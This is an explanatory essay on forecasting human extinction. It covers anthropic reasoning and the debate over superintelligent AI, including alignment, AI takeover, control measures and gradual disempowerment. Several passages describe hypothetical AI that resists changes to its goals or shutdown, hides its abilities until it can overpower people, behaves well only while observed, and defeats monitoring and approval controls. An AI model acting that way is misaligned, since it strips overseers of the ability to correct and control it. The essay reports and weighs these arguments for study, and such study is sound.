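Of the 1,400 imaginary planets that still have people, 500 are dangerous, or 36%, which makes the risk of extinction in the next age 24%. Someone who gives no weight to their planet's survival so far would still put the chance that it is dangerous at 50% and the risk at 30%, which is too high. After ten ages, about one dangerous planet and 349 safer ones would still have people. The survivors could then be almost sure that they lived on a safer planet, with a risk of about 10% per age.

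In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues along these lines that the shadow has no effect on estimates of risk. Survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, but survivors' pasts also probably contain fewer eruptions than the underlying risk would suggest. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel, and that the factor of 5.5 comes from considering only the second. By the same reasoning, the limits on natural extinction risk derived from humanity's 200,000-year record need no correction for survivorship.

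His main argument compares two observers, Jack and Jill. Jack lives on Earth, where a large eruption might have prevented his existence. Jill lives on Mars, which has no such danger, and studies Earth. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so she can estimate the risk from the number of past eruptions in the ordinary way. Jack knows everything Jill knows about Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes, so they should reach the same estimate.

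In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford (2022) describes a game of Russian roulette in which you pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again with either gun. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. You therefore have a reason to keep the same gun, which you would not have if survival were uninformative.

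### Assumptions about self-location

How exactly the two effects cancel depends on *self-location*, the question of how likely you are to be one observer rather than another. The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were picked at random from a group of observers. The *self-indication assumption* is that you should treat your existence as evidence for worlds with more observers.

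Two readers compared these assumptions in the comments on Rose (2024), *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post linking to Thomas's paper. A commenter called trammell supplied the 50% and 10% risks used here, and Lukas Finnveden added the case with a second planet. The table gives the probability that someone alive in the second age should assign to the dangerous level of risk if they started at 50%.

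| Case | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| One planet, at most two ages | 36% | 36% |
| One planet, at most three ages | 40% | 36% |
| Two planets with the same risk, at most two ages | 39% | 36% |

Both assumptions lower the probability in every case, though self-sampling sometimes lowers it less because it favours worlds with fewer observers. The probability stays at 50% only if you compare yourself solely with observers at the same stage of history, which excludes everyone who lived earlier. Trammell doubts that anyone endorses this rule. Crisford found that the anthropic shadow also requires a very large number of inhabited planets, and that it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. The shadow is therefore a weak reason to disregard a long record of survival.

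### The date of Earth's formation

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence unaffected by the selection effect. For some disasters, they could use other planets. For example, none of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Nobody could see another planet's destruction before being destroyed too.

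Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age, rather than humanity's survival so far, to estimate how often vacuum decay occurs. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If vacuum decay were common, few regions of space would last long enough to form planets so late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Using models of planet formation, Tegmark and Bostrom concluded with 95% confidence that such events are on average at least 2.5 billion years apart, and with 99.9% confidence that they are at least 1.1 billion years apart. At one event per billion years, the risk over 49 years is about 1 in 20 million.

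*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that Earth's formation date is no evidence about disasters that strike planets individually, because old and young planets are then equally likely to survive any given number of years. The method works for vacuum decay, which also prevents new planets from forming. Thomas considers it unnecessary to use the formation date even there. If survival counts as evidence, the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang rule out an average interval between such events of less than about 4.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that their bound doesn't apply to nuclear war or engineered diseases, and neither does this one.

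### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed an argument about how many humans will ever live. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, illustrates it with figures that make the steps easy to follow:

1. There are two possible futures, each with a 50% chance. In one, humanity dies out early, after 100 billion people have lived. In the other, it lasts until 100 quadrillion have lived.
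2. You learn that you are the 70 billionth person.
3. You should reason as if you were equally likely to be any of the people who ever live. Your birth rank then had a 1 in 100 billion chance in the first future and a 1 in 100 quadrillion chance in the second.
4. By Bayes's theorem, learning your rank makes the odds of early extinction a million times higher.

Someone who initially gave early extinction a 50% chance would become nearly certain of it, and someone who gave it a 0.1% chance would end up giving it 99.9%.

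Critics mostly attack the third step, which requires deciding which observers to count, such as all *Homo sapiens*, all members of the genus *Homo*, or any intelligent being, including machines. If AI systems count, the series could continue after humans go extinct. An essay published by Edge counts them and concludes that a much larger civilisation of thinking machines is unlikely to replace us. It also concludes that humanity will probably die out within a million years, but that the argument gives no information about whether AI will be the cause.

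Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, defend the basic inference and hold that the choice of observers makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough for the question. But they describe the effect as mild and easily outweighed by good evidence about the future. If one possible total number of humans is twice another, the inference only halves the larger total's probability relative to the smaller. The factor of a million in Thomas's example comes from comparing two futures that differ a millionfold in size.

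The self-indication assumption cancels the doomsday argument. Under this assumption, a future with a million times as many people makes your existence a million times as likely, which exactly offsets what you learn from your birth rank. But the assumption also favours heavily populated universes before anyone has looked for life in them. Brewer and colleagues show that, under a closely related rule, a person who had spent her whole life in a cell could be 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in 1,000 suitable planets.

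Thomas rejects the doomsday argument in another way. If you know that a coin is fair, you should normally give heads a 50% chance, and he thinks known chances of extinction should guide belief in the same way. So if the known chance of a long future is 50%, that is what you should believe after you learn your birth rank. It follows that someone who didn't know which human they were should have been almost certain of the long future, but nobody has ever been in that position. Real estimates of extinction are much less secure than the chance of heads, but the people who make them already know roughly where they are in history, so it is hard to see why they should adjust for it afterwards.

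*Against Self-Location* (2024) offers another reply, maintaining that reason permits probabilities like those in the third step but does not require them. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) points out that if there are many civilisations, short-lived and long-lived ones alike have a 70 billionth member, so having that rank is no reason to think yours is short-lived. Our early position still suggests that civilisations in general tend to be short-lived, but under many reasonable starting assumptions this weaker argument is only mildly pessimistic. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, examines the related argument that, since we are unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live, our apparent place at a turning point in history suggests that little history will follow. He thinks it avoids the main flaw of the original but does not think we have to accept its conclusion.

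### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist Richard Gott based a similar argument on time, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose something has lasted $t$ years, and nothing is special about the moment at which you observe it. The fraction of its total life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It will last at least $f$ more years if that fraction is no greater than $t/(t+f)$, so

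$$\text{chance of lasting } f \text{ more years} = \frac{t}{t+f}$$

With 95% confidence, a species' remaining lifetime is between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Its chance of lasting another 49 years is 99.98%.

Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper came out. In *Space Longevity*, he reported that the 95% range was right for 94.55% of them, with one case undecided. This is good evidence that the rule works on average when the observer arrives at an arbitrary time and knows only how long something has lasted. But a forecaster who knows when a leader's term ends can do much better. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) finds some truth in the rule but not the universal predictive power Gott claimed.

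After 81 years without nuclear war, Gott's rule gives a 62% chance of another 49 without one, almost the same as Laplace's rule. But it also gives an 81-year-old woman a 62% chance of reaching 130, which nobody would believe because we know how long people live.

The result also depends on whether we count years or births. Brewer and colleagues use an estimate that about 50 billion people have been born so far. At roughly 130 million births a year, another 6.4 billion will be born by the end of 2075. If we apply Gott's rule to births, the risk of extinction by then is 11%, compared with 0.02% if we apply it to years.

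### What this changes in a forecast for 2075

The anthropic shadow would make very little difference to the risk from natural dangers. The stricter of the two limits from humanity's 200,000-year record was a 0.056% chance of extinction over 49 years. Even if the shadow were real and made this 5.5 times too low, the limit would rise only to about 0.3%. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the shadow but still concludes that the Earth probably has at least millions of habitable years left. It also warns that a natural catastrophe might be overdue, so that a small human action such as further warming could set it off, but this warning depends on the shadow being real.

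The effect on nuclear risk is also small. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, there would usually be someone left to record it, and the correction would be at most 11%.

The doomsday argument could change a forecast greatly, but the size of the change depends on what the forecaster believes about the distant future. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to extinction by the end of 2075, in which case about 56 billion people would ever have lived. If they think the total would otherwise be 100 billion, the argument raises the 10% to about 16%. If they think it would be 100 quadrillion, the argument raises the 10% to more than 99.99%. Their evidence about the next 49 years is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to distrust the adjustment. Early extinction could also come after 2075. In Thomas's example, the last 30 billion births would take about 230 years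 at the present rate.

Civilisation has not yet lived with superintelligence, so there is no record of survival for a selection effect to distort. Gott's rule is useless here because it gives something that has lasted zero years no chance of lasting any longer. Ćirković and colleagues note that deep history is generally a poor guide to man-made dangers, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds no precedents or close analogies from which to estimate the risk from AI.

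## The arguments over what superintelligent AI would do to humanity

Forecasters have no earlier superintelligence to learn from, so they have to reason about how one would behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, make the bleakest case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, regardless of who built it or what they intended. MIRI's essay *The Problem* makes the same case.

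The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, both of which they count as normal technologies. They think people can keep control of AI without scientific breakthroughs or drastic laws.

An AI takeover would cause human extinction only if the system's goals conflicted with ours, it could overpower us, it then killed everyone, and nobody stopped it in time. Someone who confidently rejects any one of these conditions can be fairly relaxed about extinction through a takeover, but may still have to worry about losing control in ways that don't involve one.

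### Would its goals diverge from ours?

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to think this is lethally difficult, assumes two ideas. The first, *orthogonality*, is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make it kind. The second, *instrumental convergence*, is that systems with very different goals have reasons to take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off.

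MIRI illustrates this with Stockfish, a chess program. Stockfish captures pieces because doing so helps it win, not because it hates them, and when an opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. MIRI thinks any AI that can complete long, difficult projects in the real world must behave similarly, whether or not it has anything like desires. If its developers tried to change its goal, it would have a reason to resist, because the changed system would no longer pursue the original goal.

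Developers would therefore need to give the system the right goal before it became powerful, and MIRI doubts that they can. A modern AI's behaviour comes from a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the outputs score well, and many different goals could produce the same high-scoring outputs. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but gave them tastes that only tended to serve that end. For example, a liking for sugar and fat helped people to eat well until they invented junk food.

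Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope set out the opposing case in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They consider evolution a poor comparison for AI training, because natural selection could shape brains only through genes, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. Developers can also inspect the network, edit it and rerun it as often as they like. Belrose and Pope argue that language models learn human values early, before they could do anything dangerous, because moral judgements appear throughout their training text.

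The two later attacked the argument, which MIRI also makes, that most possible goals would be disastrous for humans, just as most lottery tickets lose. They replied that the same kind of counting would show that neural networks never work, because most of the networks that fit a set of training examples would give nonsense on new ones. Trained networks usually do well on new examples because training does not choose among the possibilities at random. This is a good answer to the lottery argument, but it doesn't establish which goals training favours. MIRI also distinguishes between knowing what people value and valuing it. A tiger that has learned not to eat its trainer has learned what brings the whip, but does not share the trainer's wish to stay alive.

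The two camps have since agreed on some points. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three people who had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. All five agreed that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current path, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. They still disagree about how much this matters, which depends partly on whether trial and error can fix the problem before a failure becomes fatal.

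MIRI answers that developers will face a "first critical try". They can test a system only while it is too weak to take over, and must then rely on those results once it is strong enough. In the comments on *The Problem*, Yudkowsky compared this to raising a dragon inside a city. However long the dragon takes to grow, what its keepers learn from a harmless baby has to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. He imagined 24 things changing as the dragon grew. If the keepers saw early signs of 12 and foresaw another six, the remaining six would still surprise them.

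A critic in the same discussion accepted that the two situations differ but denied that the difference must lead to disaster. The critic pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and asked why methods that reliably stopped weaker systems from scheming against their developers should fail at exactly the level where a system becomes able to take over. Another commenter contrasted car crash tests, which come very close to real crashes, with satellite tests, which engineers can run in a vacuum chamber but not without gravity. The satellite seems the fairer comparison, and engineers learned to build reliable satellites partly by losing early ones.

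Good behaviour by today's models can't settle this, because a system with bad goals and enough foresight would also behave well while it was weak. Such behaviour is almost as likely if alignment has failed as if it has succeeded, so it should change a forecast only a little. Researchers would have stronger evidence for the optimists' view if they could read a network's goals from its internal workings and correctly predict from them how it behaved in new situations, especially if this held up through several generations of more capable models. Evidence for MIRI's view would include faults that developers thought they had trained away but that kept returning in subtler forms.

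### Could it overpower everyone?

MIRI's lower estimate is that a superintelligence would be as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which amounts to about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects it to win a conflict with humanity for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an 11th-century one. It could also prepare many attempts at once, only one of which would have to work.

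The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of this kind combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast it will get there. A person can accept the first and reject the second. Speed matters because a system that became vastly superhuman within weeks would enter a world with no experience of anything like it. If it took ten years, people would have time to study weaker versions and use them for defence.

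MIRI's example of fast progress is AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the board game Go and within three days played far better than any human. Critics in the comments on *The Problem* objected that progress has usually been much slower. In chess, essay writing and programming, years passed between the first competent programs and superhuman ones, where superhuman ones exist at all. A defender of the essay conceded that its wording exaggerated. One critic thought even three years with AI systems of roughly human ability would make a takeover considerably less likely, since those systems could do much of the safety research. Yudkowsky replied that companies would not use the extra time well enough.

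The main argument for a sudden jump is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Suppose that each improvement speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement $r$ times as large. The total gain from an initial improvement of size 1 is then

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r} \quad \text{if } r < 1$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the feedback doubles the original improvement and then dies away. If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something else stops it. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says that the data are poor and that he could be wrong. In this simple model, his estimate corresponds to an $r$ of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would add only 11%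 to 25% to each improvement. But $r$ would rise as AI took over more of the research and fall as the easier discoveries ran out.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with answers that a computer can check and on open-ended work, such as choosing a research question. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan set such weaknesses aside because AI might soon overcome them, and relied instead on the experience of software companies. Many now have AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster, because people still have to do the work that nobody can specify in advance.

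Other limits lie outside the laboratory. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan explained why factories took decades to benefit from electricity. Owners first replaced steam engines with electric generators but left the belts and gears that carried the power in place. The gains came only after they rearranged factories around small motors and changed how they trained and hired workers. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years.

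MIRI accepts that a mind 10,000 times as fast would not develop technology 10,000 times as fast. But it expects a faster mind to need fewer experiments because it could plan more carefully, as space probe engineers do because each launch is expensive. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team, predicted that self-improvement would begin within two to ten years and produce models able to overcome most of the limits that sceptics list. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually, it does not follow that AI will resemble past technologies.

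That objection is strong when applied to takeover. The history of electricity is good evidence about how quickly hospitals and factories will change, but an AI inside the company that built it would not have to wait for hospitals to adopt it. It would still need things that take time to build or acquire, such as weapons, factories and the cooperation of many people. Those limits probably rule out a takeover within days of the first superintelligence, but they are much less reassuring over several years, and a forecast for 2075 may cover decades.

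Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They believe that people can control AI systems without aligning them, and that this isn't particularly hard. Operators can restrict what a system has access to, monitor what it does and require human approval for important actions. *AI 2027* agrees that such measures work on weaker systems, but predicts that they will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. MIRI adds that a system buried underground with no connections would be safe but useless, so its owners will give it access to the world.

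Another hope is that many AI systems of similar strength would keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replies by imagining a city with a hundred dragons, each with an owner who believes it is loyal. If no owner can control their dragon, having more dragons doesn't protect the city. Rivalry among AI systems would help people if some of the systems reliably sided with them, or if each system had something to gain by exposing the others' plans. Otherwise, the systems could resolve their conflicts without involving people.

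Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be tested, and the second already looks doubtful. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests, but persuading strangers to donate takes a similar skill.

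AI research itself offers a better test. If AI systems took over nearly all of it, including the choice of what to study, and progress sped up only modestly over the next few years, the case for sudden dominance would be much weaker. If progress accelerated sharply and kept accelerating, the "normal technology" view would be hard to defend, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both camps also agree that AI would not be a normal technology if, within a decade, it could do virtually everything the best humans can do.

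### Would it kill everyone?

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, describes a study he led of whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove this by working through nuclear war, disease and climate change in detail. They counted an AI's attempt as successful only if it killed every human, and did not ask whether an AI would want to do this.

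They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 in existence. People live too far apart, there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the resulting darkness would be less severe than after the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. They judged that a pathogen could plausibly cause extinction, but one that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive. Survivors would isolate themselves, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but a deliberate and hidden effort to heat the planet much further could in principle make all of it uninhabitable.

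*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for an AI to cause human extinction. The report lists four things an AI would need: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped and did not notice, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

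The study gives good reasons to doubt that a nuclear war started by an AI would kill everyone. But such a war could easily end civilisation, so the study is much less reassuring about survival to 2075.

MIRI would not accept the method, because a superintelligence would not be limited to the routes that human analysts had listed. A weak chess player can be confident of losing to Stockfish without knowing which moves will beat them, and the real world allows many more moves than chess. This is a fair reason not to treat the three routes as the only ones. But the argument rests on what we don't know, so it can't establish that an easier route exists. The chess comparison also leaves out the starting position, since chess players begin with equal armies, whereas a new AI would begin in a world that people own and run.

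MIRI also argues that an AI could cause extinction without aiming at it, just as people who clear a building site kill the crabgrass without having any interest in it. An AI that built factories to build more factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste and heat. These would reach every isolated community, so the AI would not need to seek them out. Whether industry could grow that quickly depends on the physical limits disputed above.

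The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that Vermeer's team pictured a sudden attack on a free population, whereas an AI might first take control and then have as long as it liked to wipe people out. Being numerous, adaptable and widely scattered helps people survive a disaster, but it helps much less against a ruler that can try repeatedly. The lack of hurry also weakens the case for extinction by 2075, however, because an AI with billions of years to act has no particular reason to finish by then.

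An AI in control might also leave people alive because doing so would use so little of its resources. The Earth intercepts less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a system able to use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. Even a faint concern for people, perhaps picked up from human writing, might be enough. The researcher Paul Christiano has argued along these lines. AI developers would need to achieve much less than alignment, since the system would only have to care about us slightly.

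Yudkowsky has replied that a superintelligence would not spare humanity merely because doing so would take few of its resources. A man with $170 billion does not give $77 to every stranger who asks, although that is about the same fraction of his wealth as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. MIRI adds that a superintelligence might have reason to remove people because they could build a rival one. MIRI also does not expect trade to save us. Under the economic principle of *comparative advantage*, even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone worse. But people did not go on trading with horses once they had cars, and many surplus horses were killed and made into glue.

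Horses still exist because some people cared about them. So the dispute returns to the AI's goals, though slight concern for humans might be enough to prevent extinction. A system with that much concern could keep a few thousand people in a reserve, which would not preserve civilisation. Even comfortable lives under its rule would fail the strict test of survival.

Some relevant evidence will appear well before any takeover. As long as chip factories, power stations and data centres depend on millions of human workers, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. Robots that could build and maintain these facilities without people would remove that protection. Researchers could also study motive by testing whether models trained towards flawed goals still avoid harming bystanders when this makes those goals slightly harder to achieve. It would be encouraging if models kept doing so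 as they became more capable, though they might still be behaving well only because they were being observed.

### Would society react in time?

People are likely to act if a dangerous technology gets worse. Governments regulated nuclear power, aviation and the railways in response to accidents. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* scorns extinction scenarios but still calls for independent testing and approval of at least the more powerful AI systems. The more gradually AI improves, the more chances there are for a system to do something alarming before any system can do something fatal.

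*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) describes how safety dominated public discussion of AI in September 2026. This was partly because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and partly because Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". By Sinha's count, safety concerns have taken over the discussion at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause in training the largest models. No such pause followed, and the attention that warnings attract has evidently not been enough to stop a race.

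MIRI thinks a cautious company that stops developing a dangerous AI can't make its rivals stop too, and that shutting AI down becomes more expensive as more of the economy depends on it. It also expects a sufficiently capable system to hide its abilities until it could overpower humanity, so the most important warning might never come. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" now by tracking specialised AI hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown.

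Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his team favour slowing AI development over stopping it. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their call for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, in which companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. In the team's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the two countries agree to ban runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of cautious work on alignment.

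There are serious arguments against holding AI back. Persuasion's essay argues that AI may help against other dangers, for example by speeding up vaccine development or the response to an approaching asteroid, so a ban could lead to deaths. A delay that lowered the one-time risk of the transition would leave people exposed to these other dangers for longer. *AI is not normal technology* warns that Western countries must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up their attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic restrictions would do more harm than good if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They prefer *resilience*, in which society prepares to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source.

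People on both sides of these disagreements support some of the same policies. In their joint essay, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, and that rapid self-improvement in secret would be dangerous. Narayanan has since written that regulating a fully automated cycle of AI research would be better than limiting computing power, and he quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should pursue such a cycle until it is safe. If people who expect superintelligence soon and people who doubt the idea makes sense both want to restrict fully automated research, that restriction should be easier to enact than a ban.

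Promises of this sort are easy to make when keeping them doesn't require anyone to give up the lead. The optimists would have good evidence if a serious incident led rival countries to accept binding limits and let inspectors into their data centres, or if a leading company gave up a valuable system and its competitors did not rush to replace it. Further incidents followed by statements, hearings and faster development would support MIRI's view. One successful agreement would not settle the matter, because better algorithms and cheaper hardware would let more groups build dangerous systems, and the agreement would have to cover them as well.

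### Could humanity lose without a takeover?

Even if alignment succeeds and every AI system does what its owner wants, people could still lose control slowly as companies and governments stop needing them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A company that replaces its managers with cheaper and faster AI can undercut one that doesn't. Each decision makes sense to whoever makes it, and no single leap in AI's abilities is needed. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity would have to limit AI's influence deliberately and find new ways to strengthen its own.

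Oil states lend this some support, since governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes have often been less answerable to their people. Norway is an exception, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. That would suggest that institutions that are already strong can survive people losing their economic importance. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and in this scenario it wouldn't.

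*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment and political conflict could disrupt the investment and supply chains that AI development depends on, and voters who saw their influence shrinking might use what remained to resist. Neither outcome is certain. Disruption could also weaken the institutions that protect people, and states that feared one another might keep developing AI regardless of domestic unrest.

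Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for human oversight to grow, and an increasing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI. In medicine, for example, doctors use AI to transcribe notes or offer a second opinion but still make the decisions themselves, partly because malpractice law and professional rules hold them responsible. Kulveit's argument implies that competition would eventually erode such rules. Competition does put pressure on them, but law has also kept people in jobs that machines could do. Law is less able to restrain competition between countries, because no court can make both sides keep humans in charge.

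To tell whether people are keeping control of AI, we could check whether they can still take back tasks they have delegated to it. If a government withdrew an AI system from an important task, such as setting welfare payments, and managed without it, people would still have the final say. If officials objected to a system's decisions but could no longer do the work themselves, or feared losing out to rivals if they tried, people would already be losing control. Statistics on employment or AI use would be less useful, since people can delegate a great deal and still be able to take it back.

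A small group could also use obedient AI to seize power. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI that did those jobs would remove this check, and the better aligned it was with its owner, the more dependable it would be. Rodriguez and Cox describe the possible endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is why the team's later plan spreads control of AI widely. The main counterargument is that rival companies, states and branches of government would have AI too. That is reassuring if their systems are similarly strong, but much less so if one group is a year ahead and progress is fast. A lasting gap between the best system and the second best, or secret military use by a single faction, would be a sign that this risk was growing.

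Spreading the technology widely has its own dangers. Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) argues that the basic problem is the power superintelligence would confer and how easily people could then make dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI ever goes rogue. He thinks many people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He also worries that alignment research brings dangerous capabilities sooner by making AI more useful. An AI that follows instructions perfectly will help someone who wants to start an epidemic, unless its developers or the law prevent it.

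Persuasion replies that the same AI could design vaccines quickly, perhaps even a universal one. The outcome depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. Defence is harder in one respect, because a vaccine must be tested, manufactured and distributed to billions of people, and AI can speed up those steps only so far. This is why Kapoor and colleagues, who expect highly capable models to remain widely available, make resilience central. If trials showed health authorities detecting a new disease within days and protecting most of a population within weeks, that would be strong evidence that defence can keep up. So far AI has improved the design of treatments more obviously than their delivery.

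War could do similar damage. A state that expected its rival to gain a permanent advantage from superintelligence might attack first, and commanders who relied on AI for speed would have less time to discover a false alarm like the one in 1979. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats stability between competing powers as a precondition for everything else, because nobody can build a society in which humans keep meaningful control alongside AI while the major powers are close to war. Vermeer's findings suggest that some people would survive even a full nuclear exchange, but governments would have to prevent one for civilisation to survive to 2075.

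## Estimates built by multiplying steps

A forecaster can estimate the chance of disaster by assigning a probability to each of the disputed conditions for an AI takeover and multiplying them. The result depends on how the forecaster divides up the problem, and small differences at each step compound.

The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For two events A and B,

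$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A)$$

where $P(B \mid A)$ is the chance of B given A. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. The chance of a traffic jam is 20% overall, but 50% if it rains. The chance of both rain and a jam is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. Using the overall 20% would give only 6%, because it ignores the effect of rain on traffic.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* to estimate how likely certain AI systems were to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

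In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* compares their median answers with his own.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Running product | Super-forecasters | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
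| Such systems are feasible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
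| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

To judge the premise about disempowerment, a forecaster has to assume that power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. By then, people would probably have had earlier warnings and failed to act on them well enough. A forecaster who expects people to heed early warnings should already have lowered the probability of the trillion-dollar damage. Lowering the probability of disempowerment for the same reason would count that expectation twice.

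An estimate can be badly wrong if the forecaster forgets that each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. Each running product is the chance that a premise and all the ones above it are true. Multiplying Carlsmith's six running products together, instead of his six conditional probabilities, would give 0.003%, about two thousand times too low.

Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his 5% for disasters that don't fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by just 15%, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, would double the 5%. Using low values for all the premises gave him about 1%, and using high values gave about 40%. His 5% also takes into account a 35% chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070. If somebody can, his numbers imply a risk of 8%.

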